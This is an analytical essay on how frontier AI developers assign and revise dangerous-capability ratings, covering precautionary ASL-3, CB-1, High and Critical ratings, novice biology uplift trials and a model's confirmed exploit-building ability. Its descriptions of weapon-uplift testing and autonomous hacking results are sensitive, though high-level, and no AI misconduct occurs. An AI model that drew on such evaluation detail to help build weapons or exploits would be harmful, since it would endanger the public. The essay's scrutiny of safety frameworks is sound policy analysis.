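Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its lead was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. If neither was true, the policy required no further testing, although the official in charge could still order it. A slightly updated ASL-3 model could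 therefore keep the ASL-3 safeguards without a new finding that it needed them.

Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first public release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. To decide this, the company considers factors such as the model's size, origins and scores on general tests, and it may run a lighter set of danger tests.

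These shortcuts can carry low ratings forward as easily as high ones, whereas derivative classification spreads only restrictions. OpenAI explicitly allows low ratings to carry over to models that it derives from an earlier one by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling it (training a new model to imitate the old). If the earlier model was below the High threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless the company has reason to believe that its abilities have grown significantly. If a low rating carried forward this way is wrong, a model that belongs in the High tier is left out, which makes the tier too small rather than too large.

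High ratings can also carry forward through an existing safeguards report. OpenAI's framework covers new deployments that might reach a threshold whose risks "are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Once the company has written such a report for a High model, it may be able to release a minor update under the same report without deciding again whether the update is High. Frontier models planned for public release are still tested.

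In practice, Anthropic has not given every new model the same tier. The table lists some of its releases from 2025.

| Model | Size | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | medium | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | large | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | medium | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | large | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | medium | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | small | ASL-2 |
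| Claude Opus 4.5 | large | ASL-3 |

Sonnet 4 came out alongside Opus 4 and improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in weapons-related tests, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that it did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Haiku 4.5 is better evidence against automatic copying, because it came out five months after Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says testing showed only limited risks of the model helping to produce weapons, so the company released it under ASL-2. If reusable safeguards led Anthropic to rate everything high, Haiku 4.5 should have received ASL-3 too. But Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, fast models, and the extra computing that classifiers need may matter more to customers who chose a model for its speed or price.

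The large models after Opus 4 all kept ASL-3, but Anthropic may have made a new decision each time. Its system card for Opus 4.5, which reports the model's test results, says that testing informed the choice of safety level. Sonnet 4.5 was rated a tier higher than Sonnet 4, so its rating can't have been copied from that model. The rise is consistent with a fixed threshold that medium-sized models reach a little later than large ones. Seven models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, but they rule out the simplest form of inheritance, in which every model after the first one rated High gets the same label.

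### Can a developer lower a rating?

When Anthropic released Opus 4 with its first ASL-3 rating, it was still evaluating whether the model needed the stronger safeguards. It wrote that it might go back to ASL-2 if the model didn't need them, but it set no date for deciding.

The policy in force at the time called for two kinds of review after Anthropic had treated a model as ASL-3, but neither required anyone to ask whether the model could do without the ASL-3 safeguards. The first was a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. In the second, the company had to approve the safeguards again at least once a year, to check that they were suitable and working.

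The 2026 version commits Anthropic more firmly to keeping its protections. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain safeguards "equally or more robust" than its ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The promise covers only models that could give such help, so Anthropic could still conclude that a particular model falls outside it. The policy has no procedure for doing this, but Anthropic will have regular occasions to consider it, because its periodic risk reports must discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant thresholds.

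Outside experts will review some of these reports. They must say where they disagree with Anthropic's main claims and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. A reviewer could object that a rating is too high, but the policy does not specifically require reviewers to consider whether any safeguards are stricter than necessary. A member of the public can force an agency to review a secret, but no outsider can force a developer to reconsider a rating.

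Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, after a model's first round of tests, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework has no separate procedure for withdrawing an earlier finding, but these options don't prevent the group from looking at a model again. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the rewrite it announced in August could change the procedure.

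Google DeepMind comes closest to having a written procedure for lowering a rating. If a model sets off an alert threshold too early, the company may move the threshold, though this corrects the alert before a rating is assigned. The company also reviews its framework at least once a year and may redefine the levels, which could change the ratings of several models at once.

No developer seems to have publicly lowered a precautionary rating after investigating it. OpenAI did resolve its doubt about Astra, but it confirmed the Critical rating. Lowered ratings may be rare because most ratings are correct or because nobody finishes the investigation, and we can't tell which from their absence alone.

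Even a thorough investigation may not justify a lower rating. OpenAI treats any one round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If testers fail to get useful weapons advice from a model, they may have used the wrong methods. New methods can raise the estimate of a model's ability, but they can't lower it below what testers have already demonstrated.

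The way companies define their thresholds also keeps ratings from expiring. A secret can lose its sensitivity when the information becomes public elsewhere. But OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons against what people could do with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing models with the best ones of 2023. If every free chatbot could do what Opus 4 could do in 2025, a rating based on such a fixed comparison would still stand. This is reasonable, because an ability that helps terrorists is still dangerous when it is common. But one company's safeguards would then prevent less harm, because a terrorist could use another chatbot.

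### When copying a rating makes sense

Copying a High rating to a stronger successor is usually good reasoning. Suppose a company rates a model High if it thinks the model has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, and it estimates 3% for model A. If model B is at least as capable as A at everything relevant to the danger, B's chance of being dangerous must be at least 3%, so B belongs in the High tier too. Testing B could change its rating only if the results also gave the company reason to think that A was safer than it had believed.

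The argument fails if the new model is weaker in the relevant area, even if it is better overall. A small model may write excellent code but know little virology, and a developer might deliberately leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 therefore need their own assessment more than the next Opus does.

Copying also makes the errors correlated. Suppose the company releases ten models with the same abilities as A and rates them all High. The ten ratings are either all correct or all false alarms, depending on whether A is dangerous. The expected number of false alarms is 9.7, the same as if the ten risks were independent, but finding out whether A is dangerous would tell the company whether all ten ratings are correct.

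A precautionary rating is therefore more worth investigating when many models will inherit it. Suppose a false alarm loses the company 1 unit of value, and a careful trial that would settle the question uses 5. For model A alone, the trial would save an expected 0.97 units, so the company should skip it and accept the High rating. For all ten models, it would save an expected 9.7 units, about twice what it uses. A company that considers each model separately could decide against the trial ten times and end up with ten false alarms.

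The calculation assumes that the models don't improve. If model B is more capable than model A, a trial that clears A doesn't clear B, so the company has to run another. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model. By October 2025 it had released Opus 4.1, also under ASL-3. A year-long trial may therefore end after the company has replaced the model being tested. The result would still be useful for smaller models that reach the same level later, and a finding that the old model was dangerous would apply to every stronger successor.

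## When AI developers could not rule out a higher tier

Every copied High rating depends on an earlier one, and several of the earliest were precautionary. The top tiers began to accumulate false alarms in 2025 if later evidence has shown that most of the models with precautionary ratings belonged in a lower tier. If it has confirmed most of those ratings, the developers only assigned them before the evidence was available.

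### The ratings so far

The table lists the main cases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic began labeling its chemistry and biology thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Nearly the same ability required ASL-3 in 2025. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

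| Model | Date | Risk | Rating | Basis | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | precautionary | a laboratory trial of several models, including this one, found no significant help to novices; no published decision either way |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | hacking | alert only | below the critical level | nothing decisive |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | biology and chemistry | High | precautionary | nothing decisive |
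| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | weapons of mass destruction | alert only | below the critical level | nothing decisive |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | hacking | High | precautionary | OpenAI assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | biology and chemistry | CB-1 | "treated as" CB-1 | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had the ability |
| Astra | August 7, 2026 | hacking | Critical | precautionary | OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 |
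| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | biology and chemistry | CB-1 | confirmed | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | biology and chemistry | CB-1 | "treated as" CB-1 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | biology and chemistry | below CB-2 | judged not to have crossed | – |

Four of these ratings, for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, were clearly precautionary. OpenAI has confirmed Astra's rating, but nobody has publicly confirmed or withdrawn the other three.

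In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High tier in biology, although its o3 model was still below it. A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for the user, with the safeguards for a High model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and it called the rating a precaution. It had conceded in June that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make such a weapon. The company's first High rating for hacking, in February 2026, was also a precaution.

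Google DeepMind's alerts are milder. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for weapons of mass destruction, but it did not place either model at a Critical Capability Level. An alert resembles a precautionary rating because in both cases the developer sees signs of danger but has no proof. Yet a count of high ratings would include Opus 4 and leave out Deep Think, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

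Anthropic's recent wording is harder to classify. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, and in July it used the same phrase for Opus 5. The phrase could express either caution or a belief that the models had those abilities. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judged that the model did have them. So about 15 months after Anthropic failed to rule out the threshold for Opus 4, it concluded that a successor had crossed nearly the same one. If that conclusion is right, the warning about Opus 4 may have come early, but the abilities it warned about did later appear.

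### Claude Opus 4: a doubt that nobody settled

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next top model, Opus 4, stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice at running them. The safeguards on Opus 4 are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do, and the test results are better evidence.

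Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test is hard enough that any model passing it probably has the ability. Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests for Opus 4, because rule-in tests typically require trials with human participants.

Anthropic ran one small human trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing each Claude group's score by the internet-only score gives the "uplift", which was 1.70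 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below both numbers, and all the participants made critical errors. But Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3.

The table compares Opus 4 with the two models that Anthropic kept at ASL-2.

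| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a weapon | acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology project 1 | rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | lower than Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology project 2 | rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | lower than Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
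| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The virology projects and the uplift trial were the main reasons the higher tier could not be ruled out. Each project tested whether a model with software tools could complete, on paper, the many steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one project and came close on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

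Other results pointed the other way. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable. None of the models could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Opus 4 matched or beat human experts on three of four sets of general laboratory questions but scored well below them at interpreting figures.

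The human trial could hardly have confirmed the rating. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude's help would have been only four times as high, short of the fivefold uplift that would have indicated significant risk. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the largest possible value was 0.75. The groups were also tiny, and Anthropic reported margins of 13 percentage points on both the internet-only score and the Opus 4 score. If each average could be off by that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds for the ratio.

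The rating also depended on judgment, not just on the scores. Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in bars on both virology projects, which under Anthropic's own rules required further evaluation. Anthropic nevertheless ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, noting that it was below the rule-in bar. Opus 4 was also below that bar on the second project. The staff evidently weighed all the results together, and their conclusion was reasonable, since Opus 4 was clearly stronger than Sonnet 4 on the uplift trial and both projects. But another team with the same scores could have rated the models differently.

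Few other developers had even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic with a trial of this type.

Anthropic has not publicly settled whether Opus 4 needed the higher tier. Its Frontier Red Team, which researches dangerous AI abilities, later continued to describe the rating as precautionary. By February 2026 the company had released three newer versions of Opus, but it wrote that month that its evidence on biological risk remained ambiguous.

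### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy that February, it described this as a general problem, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick, easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Better evidence required long laboratory studies, and by the time a study was complete, more powerful models were available.

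One of Anthropic's quick tests used virology questions with images, and its threshold was the human experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that score, and Anthropic still rated the model ASL-2. When Opus 4 beat it too, Anthropic called the test saturated. A test that every new model passes no longer helps separate dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic can make the test harder, but the new version may also be saturated a few models later.

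Laboratory trials avoid that problem because they measure what people can do, but they are slow. The largest began five weeks after the release of Opus 4 and lasted eight weeks. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out before it ended, and the organizers gave participants access to both. The results appeared almost nine months after Opus 4's release.

The ambiguity also made it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached an important threshold to argue that other companies and governments should act too. Instead, it found that "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case". A company following a cautious rule needs only a small chance of danger to act. A government considering costly rules for a whole industry will probably want to know whether the chance is 3% or 60%, and "we cannot rule it out" is compatible with both. Outsiders who already suspect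 that alarming ratings are marketing have even less reason to be persuaded.

A precautionary rating can thus protect the public from one company's model while doing little to warn anyone about similar models elsewhere. This loss of information would occur even with the first rating, before any inflation.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether the 2025 ratings were too high is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models, which included Opus 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers turned off. All participants received four hours of training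 in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of their five tasks made up the core of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

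The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The secondary results favor AI slightly. The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded versus 55.3% without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of several comparisons, so chance is a plausible explanation. People with AI also grew their cells successfully about six days sooner.

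Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. When they divided the work more finely into 22 steps, the group with AI was ahead at 21.

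Records of the participants' work suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

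The trial was much less sensitive than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the low success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### Were the 2025 ratings too high?

The laboratory trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 really belonged in ASL-3. Anthropic's own study found that people with the model scored 2.53 times as well at planning a weapon, but it didn't test laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, AI raised success by an estimated factor of 1.42, and even the top of the interval, 2.62, is a little below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's study scored plans and the trial counted successful experiments, but Anthropic itself called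 text-based trials much weaker stand-ins for the real world.

But this evidence isn't strong enough to make a cautious company lower the rating. Suppose that before the trial a company thought there was a 10% chance that its model doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 90% chance that it made no difference. If the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, learning only that the result was not significant should reduce the company's estimate from 10% to about 7%. Using the exact counts, four successes against five, reduces it to a little over 4%. If the company gives a High rating to any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, and it regards a doubling as dangerous, the model stays High.

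The trial could also understate the danger. Participants could switch freely between models, so the result averages over all of them rather than measuring Opus 4 alone. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Small benefits could also multiply over a long project. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise almost sixfold. The trial found no sign of such multiplication across the three core tasks, for which the pooled estimate was only 1.32.

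Other limits could make the trial overstate the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. A real attacker would have to do the work that the trial left out, and it is unclear how much AI would help with it.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic also considered its laboratory evidence inconclusive. It didn't name the study, but it was probably referring to this one, which came out six days earlier and was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Opus 4 was more likely than not a false alarm in the strict sense that it fell short of the threshold. Rating it ASL-3 could still have been right, because a cautious rule is supposed to produce many false alarms.

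### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to confirmation in 25 days

OpenAI was much quicker to settle a similar doubt about hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests over a few days in early August showed a large advance in Astra's ability to write code and attack computer systems. The company concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical tier, and announced this the next day.

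A model reaches that tier if it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol had been at the lower High tier.

While it was still investigating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

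On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold and described three groups of tests. The first was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen information about those flaws in training. A perfect score also can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of V8 much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which contamination would not easily explain.

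In the third group, experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that was triggered by opening a web page file, escaped the isolation that normally contains a page's code, and ran commands on the user's computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results are far stronger than a failure to rule something out, because a working attack demonstrates the ability directly. But they don't quite match OpenAI's definition, which refers to "many" critical systems, while the company described successes against one browser, its engine and one operating system. The assessments were also "expert-led", so it's unclear how much guidance the model received. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and a model that can break into these products can probably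 break into more than a few others. Still, the confirmed rating involved some judgment.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra despite the rating, because the company had concluded that its new safeguards made the risk acceptable.

OpenAI could resolve its doubt sooner than Anthropic partly because hacking is easier to test than biology. Testers can have a model attack a copy of a real browser in a closed environment and see within hours whether the attack works. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a real pandemic virus, so researchers must use harmless substitutes and wait weeks for people to learn laboratory skills. OpenAI also investigated Astra before releasing it, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 with its safeguards already in place and so had less reason to hurry.

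Further testing can prove a danger more easily than it can exclude one, so developers will confirm some precautionary ratings and seldom withdraw any, even if most are false alarms. A record of one confirmation, Astra's, and no withdrawals is therefore about what we should expect whether or not most precautionary ratings are correct.

### Would the same evidence have earned a lower rating earlier?

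The cleanest test of whether developers have lowered their bar for a high rating would be to have today's raters rate old test results without knowing which model produced them. No developer seems to have published such an experiment, so the best available evidence comes from comparing models.

Anthropic's results from early 2025 mostly fit a constant standard. Under the same grading rules, models with an uplift of 1.53 and 1.70 received ASL-2, and Opus 4, with 2.53, received ASL-3. The Opus 4 result hints at a falling cut-off, because 2.53 was still within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. The company had already decided to protect its next top model, and it may have read a borderline result more cautiously because the safeguards were ready. But the virology results also supported a higher rating for Opus 4, so the rating didn't depend on the uplift trial alone.

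Anthropic seems to have become less willing to raise a rating to the next tier because of doubt. In June 2026 it judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 as well, with some uncertainty. Mythos 5 might have received the higher rating if the doubt rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy had still applied.

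That is the opposite of inflation, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had reworded the CB-2 threshold as well as dropping the old doubt rule. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new version narrower. The lower rating also had less effect than it might seem. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post from June 2026, Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, though it judged that the model had crossed only one.

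The November judgment on Mythos 5.2 shows how hard such comparisons have become. Anthropic asked teams to use the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

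Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what number would have put it above. For Opus 4, Anthropic had published bars of 2.8 and 5. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, notes that the company had begun to put less emphasis on such bars and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may produce better decisions, since the old bars were crude and Anthropic did not follow them strictly. But without a bar, an outsider can't check whether 15 days would have led to a higher rating a year earlier or would lead to one a year from now.

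Much of the rise in ratings reflects real growth in the models' abilities. Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests that mattered most, and Astra did things that OpenAI had not seen from GPT-5.6 Sol. The hacking tests closely resemble the real danger, so inflation is a poor explanation for the Critical rating.

In biology, a model's test scores may rise more than the danger it poses. The laboratory trial found only a modest benefit from models that did very well on written questions. If scores rise faster than a novice's chance of making a weapon, ratings based on them will inflate even if the raters never change their standards. The ratings would not inflate if the danger catches up, for example because newer models stop making the mistakes with DNA sequences that held participants back in 2025. Another trial, with newer models and large enough to detect a doubling, would be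 needed to settle this.

The timing of the ratings is also ambiguous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each issued their first warning about biological weapons or weapons of mass destruction between May and August 2025. Their models may have reached similar abilities at about the same time, as rival models often do. But each company could also see the others' announcements, and after the first precautionary rating, a rival with an equally capable model would have found it awkward to claim that it had no doubts.

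## How the requirements of a tier change once models reach it

A tier can lose its meaning even if every model in it belongs there, if a company gradually weakens its requirements for models it rates High. Outsiders are less likely to notice this dilution than a suspiciously low rating, because the label stays the same.

A tier's requirements can become weaker in practice as more models reach it, even if the company doesn't rewrite its policy. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of expert time a year for attacking the safeguards on its High models. With two such models, each gets 500 hours, but with ten, each gets only 100 unless the company budgets more time.

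### Compartments above Top Secret

Governments can also deal with a crowded top tier by adding restrictions for the secrets they care about most. In the United States, Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover such things as weapons under development. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs approval for the particular compartment to read this material. Compartments are formally extra restrictions on top of a level, and some of the material in them is only Secret, although people often call compartments levels above Top Secret.

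Overuse of Top Secret could create a demand for compartments. The more papers officials mark Top Secret, the more staff need the clearance to do their jobs, and the fewer people the label keeps out. By 2012 about 1.4 million people held Top Secret clearances. An official who wanted only 50 people to know about a new satellite needed a compartment to restrict access further.

But overuse of Top Secret can't explain how compartments began, because they came first. During the Second World War, before the United States adopted the Top Secret level in 1944, American codebreakers limited who could read decrypted Japanese messages, known as Magic. If Japan had learned that the Americans were reading its messages, it would have changed its codes, so every additional reader was a risk. That risk would justify compartments even if officials never overclassified anything. Later compartments, called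 Talent and Keyhole, protected photographs from spy planes and satellites.

Overuse of Top Secret may have contributed to the later growth of compartments. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy reported in 1997 that there were about 300 intelligence compartments, down from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s. Spending on new weapons and satellites was also heavy in the 1980s, so the peak doesn't show that officials had lost faith in Top Secret. The later drop shows that compartments can also be removed. Under Barack Obama's order, an agency may create a Special Access Program only if a law requires it, or if the threat is exceptional and the normal rules for access are insufficient. Those rules are more likely to be insufficient if a million people already qualify for access under them.

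### OpenAI's first two frameworks

AI companies have mostly rewritten what their tiers require instead of adding compartments. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework committed the company to releasing only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). Its newer ratings measure something different, so its later release of several models rated High and one rated Critical did not break that commitment.

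In 2023 OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, with and without safeguards. The limits on release and development depended on the rating with safeguards. The 2025 framework rates only what the model can do without safeguards. Under either framework, OpenAI could have released a model capable of teaching a novice to make a known biological weapon if its filters reliably blocked such requests.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
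|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | the model without safeguards, then with them | the model without safeguards |
| Release of a High model | safeguards must bring the rating down to Medium or lower | safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development of a Critical model | safeguards must bring the rating down to High or lower | OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and must apply sufficient safeguards during development |
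| Critical hacking ability, first definition | attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Enabling anyone to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Mass persuasion | a tracked risk with its own tiers | outside the framework |

The more important change was in how OpenAI decides that safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 framework, the company would repeat its danger tests on the model with its safeguards in place, looking for the worst case. If the model still gave a novice meaningful help with a weapon, it stayed at High and OpenAI could not release it. If it gave only experts some extra help with a known weapon, it was rated Medium and OpenAI could release it.

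Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. This is more sensible in some ways, because the group can consider protections that a test of the model would miss, such as monitoring that catches a user after several attempts. But an outsider could in principle have checked whether a protected model scored Medium under the earlier framework, while the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", has no fixed meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, concluded for this reason that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

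OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium tiers, saying it had not used them in its operations. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that everyone had agreed to the release of Medium models, but argues that the lower tiers had helped people compare models. Removing the Medium tier also meant that OpenAI could no longer require safeguards to bring a High model down to Medium.

Critical, the top tier, became easier to reach in hacking and harder to reach in biology. Astra's published attacks on one browser and one operating system would not have met the 2023 hacking standard, which required attacks on all software projects. The model might still have qualified under a second definition, which hardly changed and covers planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal. In biology, a model that enabled people with no training to make a known weapon would have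 been Critical in 2023 but is only High under the 2025 text.

Critical also became harder to reach in AI research. In 2023 a model qualified if it could conduct research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing. Since 2025 it has had to be a superhuman research scientist, or to produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

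OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and moved the problem to its usage policies and its investigations of influence operations. This change removed a tier that models could have reached, rather than diluting one they had already reached. In 2023, a model as persuasive as someone able to sway a whole country would have been rated High.

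Other requirements became stricter. The 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that causes harm on its own initiative, before OpenAI uses a model rated High for hacking on a large scale internally. It also introduced the written reports on safeguards. But OpenAI promised less outside checking than before. In 2023 it said independent auditors would check its ratings and safeguards, as often as the company chose. In 2025 it committed to outside testing only if it judged that a release warranted it and suitable testers were available.

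The 2025 rewrite replaced a crude rule with a judgment that could turn out stricter or weaker, so it did not simply loosen the requirements. For High models, this change came three months before OpenAI first gave a model that rating in biology.

### What Critical required of Astra

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It had no such model and expected to update the framework again before it had one. Stelling and colleagues call this practice "deferred specification" and point out that it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materializes. It also leaves no original requirement to compare with later ones, so nobody can tell whether a company has weakened its requirements.

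On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI was still only planning to revise the framework. It then confirmed the rating using the 2025 thresholds.

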